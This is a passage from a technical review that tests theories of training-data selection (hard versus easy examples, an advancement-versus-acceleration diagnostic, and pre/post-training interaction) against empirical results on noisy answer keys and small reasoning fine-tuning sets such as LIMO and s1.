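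In these fits, removing exact duplicates left 83% of the data but cut the computing needed to reach a given loss about a hundredfold. That figure and the rankings at the size of the largest current models are extrapolated far beyond the runs. The team represents today's scale with Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as their largest model. Data also runs out, as Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. A heavily filtered collection can be too small for a developer whose computing budget keeps growing.

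### When to keep the hard examples

Dohmatob and colleagues ask when a learner does better with a small part of a pool of examples than with all of it. In their model, each example is a random point in a high-dimensional space, and its true class depends on which side of a flat boundary it lies. A labeller labels the examples using its own boundary, which may be tilted relative to the true one. A selector uses a third boundary to decide which examples to keep. The learner then fits a linear classifier to the kept examples by least squares.

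The quality of the labeller, $\rho$, is the cosine of the angle between its boundary and the true one. The quality of the selector, $\rho_*$, is the same cosine for the selector's boundary. A labeller whose boundary is 18° off has $\rho=0.95$ and mislabels 18/180, or 10%, of the points. A point is hard if it lies close to the selector's boundary and easy if it lies far away. In one version, the selector also drops points whose label differs from its own prediction.

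Their first theorem gives the classifier's exact error when the numbers of examples and dimensions both grow without limit in a fixed ratio. In simulations with 200 dimensions, the formula was off by 1.8% on average. A second theorem fixes the share of examples to keep and assumes plentiful data:

- If the labeller and the selector are both nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error.
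- If the labeller is flawed but the selector is nearly perfect, keeping the easiest gives the lowest error.

This happens because a tilted labeller makes most of its mistakes near the true boundary. The labeller that is wrong on 10% of points overall is wrong on 38% of those at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, but on only 0.1% of those at a distance of 1, which is about the typical distance. The hard examples near the boundary give the most information about where it lies, but a flawed labeller gets many of them wrong. The textbook rule misses this effect because it assumes errors are spread evenly.

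The second theorem compares sets of equal size, so it does not show that a small set can beat the whole pool. To examine that, Dohmatob and colleagues plot the error against the share of examples kept, for four situations. The learner does best with all the examples when data is scarce or the labeller is weak. Keeping a small share of hard examples is better only when data is plentiful and the labeller is strong. However, the printed settings for the strong labeller cannot be right, because they put the selector in perfect agreement with the truth but 60° away from a labeller that also agrees perfectly with the truth.

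The advantage of a small hard set also depends on the learner. Least squares fits every example to a score of exactly +1 or −1, so it penalizes a distant point for scoring beyond its target even when the point is on the correct side. Discarding distant points therefore lets it locate the boundary more precisely. A learner that gives little weight to points it already classifies with confidence gains less from discarding them.

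The team tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. They trained image classifiers on part or all of the collection, then used each one both to relabel the images and to select among them. With a classifier trained on 160,000 images, keeping the easy examples worked better. With one trained on all 1.2 million, keeping the hard examples worked better and came close to training on the true labels. This agrees with the second theorem, although here the same classifier labelled and selected the images, so its selections shared its labelling mistakes.

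### The AIME scores as a test

Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain why small training sets seemed to work better on the AIME as a whole, while large sets worked better on its hardest questions. They treat the base model as the labeller. The base model is strong on most AIME questions, so a small set of hard examples should work best for those, but it is weak on the hardest questions and should need more data for them.

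In these experiments, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and human experts wrote the solutions, and the base model was only the student. If the labeller in the theory is the teacher rather than the base model, the labeller's quality is the same whichever test questions an evaluator later counts, so the theory no longer explains why the two groups differ.

Under the second theorem, easy examples are better when the labeller is weak, whereas LIMO and s1 selected hard ones. It is also doubtful that the smaller set was better at all, because in the like-for-like s1 comparison it did no better than the large one. The theory can explain the narrower finding that 1,000 chosen examples beat 1,000 random ones from the same pool, but only by analogy, since it concerns drawing a flat boundary between two classes and the models were trained to write long solutions.

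### A better result or only a faster one

In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two effects of curation that a comparison at one training length mixes up. (This is not the team that trained on a single problem.) Curation gives advancement if it improves the best result the model can reach with unlimited data, and acceleration if it lets the model reach the same result with fewer examples.

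Their main result is that selecting data can improve the model only if the training data differ from the target, meaning the material on which the model will be tested. Without this mismatch, training minimises the same loss that is measured on the target. With unlimited data, training on everything then reaches the lowest possible loss, so no selection can do better. The argument assumes that training finds that minimum. The mismatch must also be correctable, so the pool has to contain some data closer to the target than the pool's average.

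They illustrate the result with a classifier like that of Dohmatob and colleagues, except that the learner places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the labels are right, no selection beats the full pool. If the labeller's boundary is at an angle $\phi$ to the true one, a learner trained on everything reproduces the labeller's boundary and ends with an error of $\phi/\pi$, or 10% at 18°. Dropping the wrongly labelled examples leaves an empty wedge between the two boundaries. The learner then puts its boundary in the middle of the wedge, which halves the error, to 5% at 18°, and more data doesn't remove this advantage.

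By this definition, when the labeller and selector are perfect in Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, hard examples give only acceleration, because with unlimited data any choice of examples leads to the true boundary. Their appendix on predicting numbers instead of classes does contain an advancement. With a labeller 18° off and unlimited data, training on everything leaves a squared error of 0.098, and extreme pruning by a perfect selector can lower it to 0.0024.

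Wang and colleagues also propose a diagnostic, $\Delta$, that a developer can compute before curating anything:

1. Train a model on the uncurated data, for about a tenth of the planned run or longer.
2. Measure its loss on the target and on data it has already trained on, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Do the same with a reference model that has not trained on this data, to allow for one kind of text being harder to predict than the other.
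4. Subtract the reference model's difference from the trained model's and drop the sign.

For a single pool and target, this is

$$\Delta = \big|\,(L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{train}})_{\text{model}} - (L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{train}})_{\text{reference}}\,\big|$$

With several kinds of text, the developer weights the losses by each kind's share and adds up the absolute differences. Suppose the trained model has a loss of 1.7 on the target and 1.5 on its training data, and the reference model has losses of 2.0 and 1.9 on the same two sets. Then $\Delta=|0.2-0.1|=0.1$. Wang and colleagues call $\Delta$ meaningful if it is more than three standard deviations above the average for runs in which the training data and target match.

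They tested the diagnostic in two ways, with five runs per setting. In the first, 160-million-parameter models trained on seven kinds of text in proportions chosen by five published methods. In the second, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama continued pretraining on either five billion tokens of mathematical web pages or a selected 60% of them. For the second experiment, the table shows the two selection methods that use a sample of the target.

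| Experiment and target | $\Delta$ | Measure | Uncurated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions, same mix as training | 0.076 | perplexity (lower is better) | 19.7 | 19.7 to 20.2 |
| Proportions, one kind of text missing from training | 0.468 | perplexity | 49.2 | 40.2 to 41.1 |
| Proportions, small pool with much repetition | 0.649 | perplexity | 28.6 | 26.0 to 28.2 |
| Selection, more of the same web pages | 0.016 | accuracy on eight tests (%) | 17.2 | 14.5 and 17.5 |
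| Selection, worked mathematics exercises | 0.158 | accuracy on eight tests (%) | 17.2 | 27.1 and 31.3 |

Curation gave consistent gains only where $\Delta$ was large. In the first row of the table, one method was ahead by 3.5 points of perplexity midway through training, but the lead had vanished by the end, as expected if the method only sped up training. When Wang and colleagues gradually shifted the target from web pages to exercises, the better selection method's gain rose with $\Delta$ from 0.3 to 14.1 points. A large $\Delta$ does not guarantee a large gain, though, since the repetition setting has the highest $\Delta$ in the table but a smaller gain than the setting with a missing kind of text.

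The threshold is also easy to pass. The standard deviation between matched runs is only about 0.001, so a tiny mismatch counts as meaningful.

The choice of target matters more than the arithmetic. The last two rows use the same eight accuracy tests, and the web pages are equally unlike those tests in both. Selecting for worked exercises nearly doubled the accuracy, but $\Delta$ is close to zero when the target is held-out web pages. A developer who measured $\Delta$ against that target would see little reason to select data and would miss the gain.

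### Fine-tuning that overwrites pretraining

These theories ignore what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) focuses on this prior knowledge. It analyses a single simplified language-model layer that must infer the weights of a linear rule from input-output pairs. Pretraining covers some directions of the input space well, and the final test also includes directions that pretraining barely covered.

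In their version of SFT, the model trains on a correct series of intermediate estimates of the weights. They prove that the solution closest to the pretrained model takes its values from the fine-tuning data in every direction the data contains, and keeps the pretrained values everywhere else. The best examples therefore lie only in the directions that pretraining missed, where the pretrained model makes its largest errors. If the examples also contain a little material from familiar directions, a larger set covers more of those directions and overwrites more of the values that pretraining got right.

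This gives a reason a few hard examples could beat many mixed ones, even if every example is correct. The reasoning depends on the model fitting the fine-tuning data completely, but a language model that makes a few passes through a large set may not come close.

For reinforcement learning, Javanmard and colleagues recommend large sets of tasks that are not too difficult for the model. But they represent reinforcement learning as ordinary regression on correct final answers, without rollouts or advantages, so their analysis does not cover incorrect answer keys. It also doesn't explain how Qwen models could gain so much from training on a single problem.

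### The theories and wrong answer keys

Under the textbook rule, no number of examples is enough at a flip rate of 50%. Yet the model of Yang and colleagues still improved from 24.8% to about 36% with half of the keys wrong. A wrong key flips the scores of only the right answer and one wrong answer. The rule also underestimates the harm from low noise rates, because it assumes that errors average out, and errors from active wrong keys do not.

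The quality-aware law wrongly predicts that the larger dataset would do better in Yang and colleagues' comparison. By its conversion rate for web text, 4,000 problems with 50% wrong answer keys should be equivalent to about 2,000 clean ones, and 800 problems with 10% wrong keys to only about 720, but the 800 gave the better result. The law doesn't account for whether errors are scattered or all in the same direction, and its constants come from pretraining, where the model doesn't write its own answers.

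The theory of Dohmatob and colleagues comes closer, because a labeller with a tilted boundary makes systematic mistakes that cluster on hard examples, as the model's own wrong answers do. It implies that one should keep the easy examples. Yang and colleagues tried something similar, keeping only the examples with the lowest loss, but it failed, probably because such examples often come from unanimous groups. The theory cannot represent these groups because it has fixed labels and no rollouts.

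Wang and colleagues' distinction fits best. Active wrong keys, which the model sometimes matches, create a mismatch because training rewards agreement with the key while the test rewards the right answer. More data from the same source does not remove the resulting loss, and it largely did not when Yang and colleagues enlarged their set fivefold. Wrong keys that the model never matches create no such mismatch, so removing them should mainly save computing. Selection can only choose among existing examples, so it cannot help with Zhu and Kang's fully wrong set, where the developer has to correct the keys.

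The diagnostic needs a loss on given text, which RLVR does not have. A natural substitute would be to compare the training reward with accuracy on a small set of verified problems. This would have clearly revealed Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, which, compared with correct keys, raised the training reward but lowered test scores. Nobody has tested whether the comparison gives warning early enough to be useful.

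### The theories and small fine-tuning sets

The textbook rule badly underestimates the value of s1's training data. Only 53.6% of its 1,000 traces reach the right answer, a noise rate of 46.4%, so by the rule they are worth $1{,}000\times(1-0.928)^2\approx5$ clean examples. Yet training on them raised the AIME score by more than 20 points in two separate evaluations. The rule counts a whole trace as noise if its final answer is wrong, although most of its steps may be sound.

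Under the quality-aware law, a small set can beat a larger one only if it is much cleaner. With the tradeoff between quality and quantity found for web text, 1,000 clean examples would match 2,000 half-corrupted ones, a twofold difference in size, while the LIMO debate concerns hundredfold differences. Because the law describes training from scratch, it also cannot explain why the LIMO examples worked so much better on Qwen2.5 than on the older Qwen1.5.

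The s1 comparison looks like acceleration, because training on the 1,000 chosen examples nearly matched training on all 59,000 and took far less computing. The large differences between problem sources in the OpenThoughts experiments look more like mismatches, because they appeared at a fixed number of examples and updates. Both readings are provisional, since Wang and colleagues define the two effects by the result with unlimited data, and no team has taken these comparisons far enough to see where the scores level off.

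Javanmard and colleagues' theory does allow for prior knowledge, and it agrees with the choice of hard problems in LIMO and s1. One result seems to match its prediction that larger sets can do harm: Ye and colleagues' model did worse on the AIME after training on 100,000 random NuminaMath examples than before. However, the cause may be the style of those solutions rather than the number of examples, because the models trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces kept improving on hard questions up to about 10,000 examples, and the model trained on a million OpenThoughts examples did better still.
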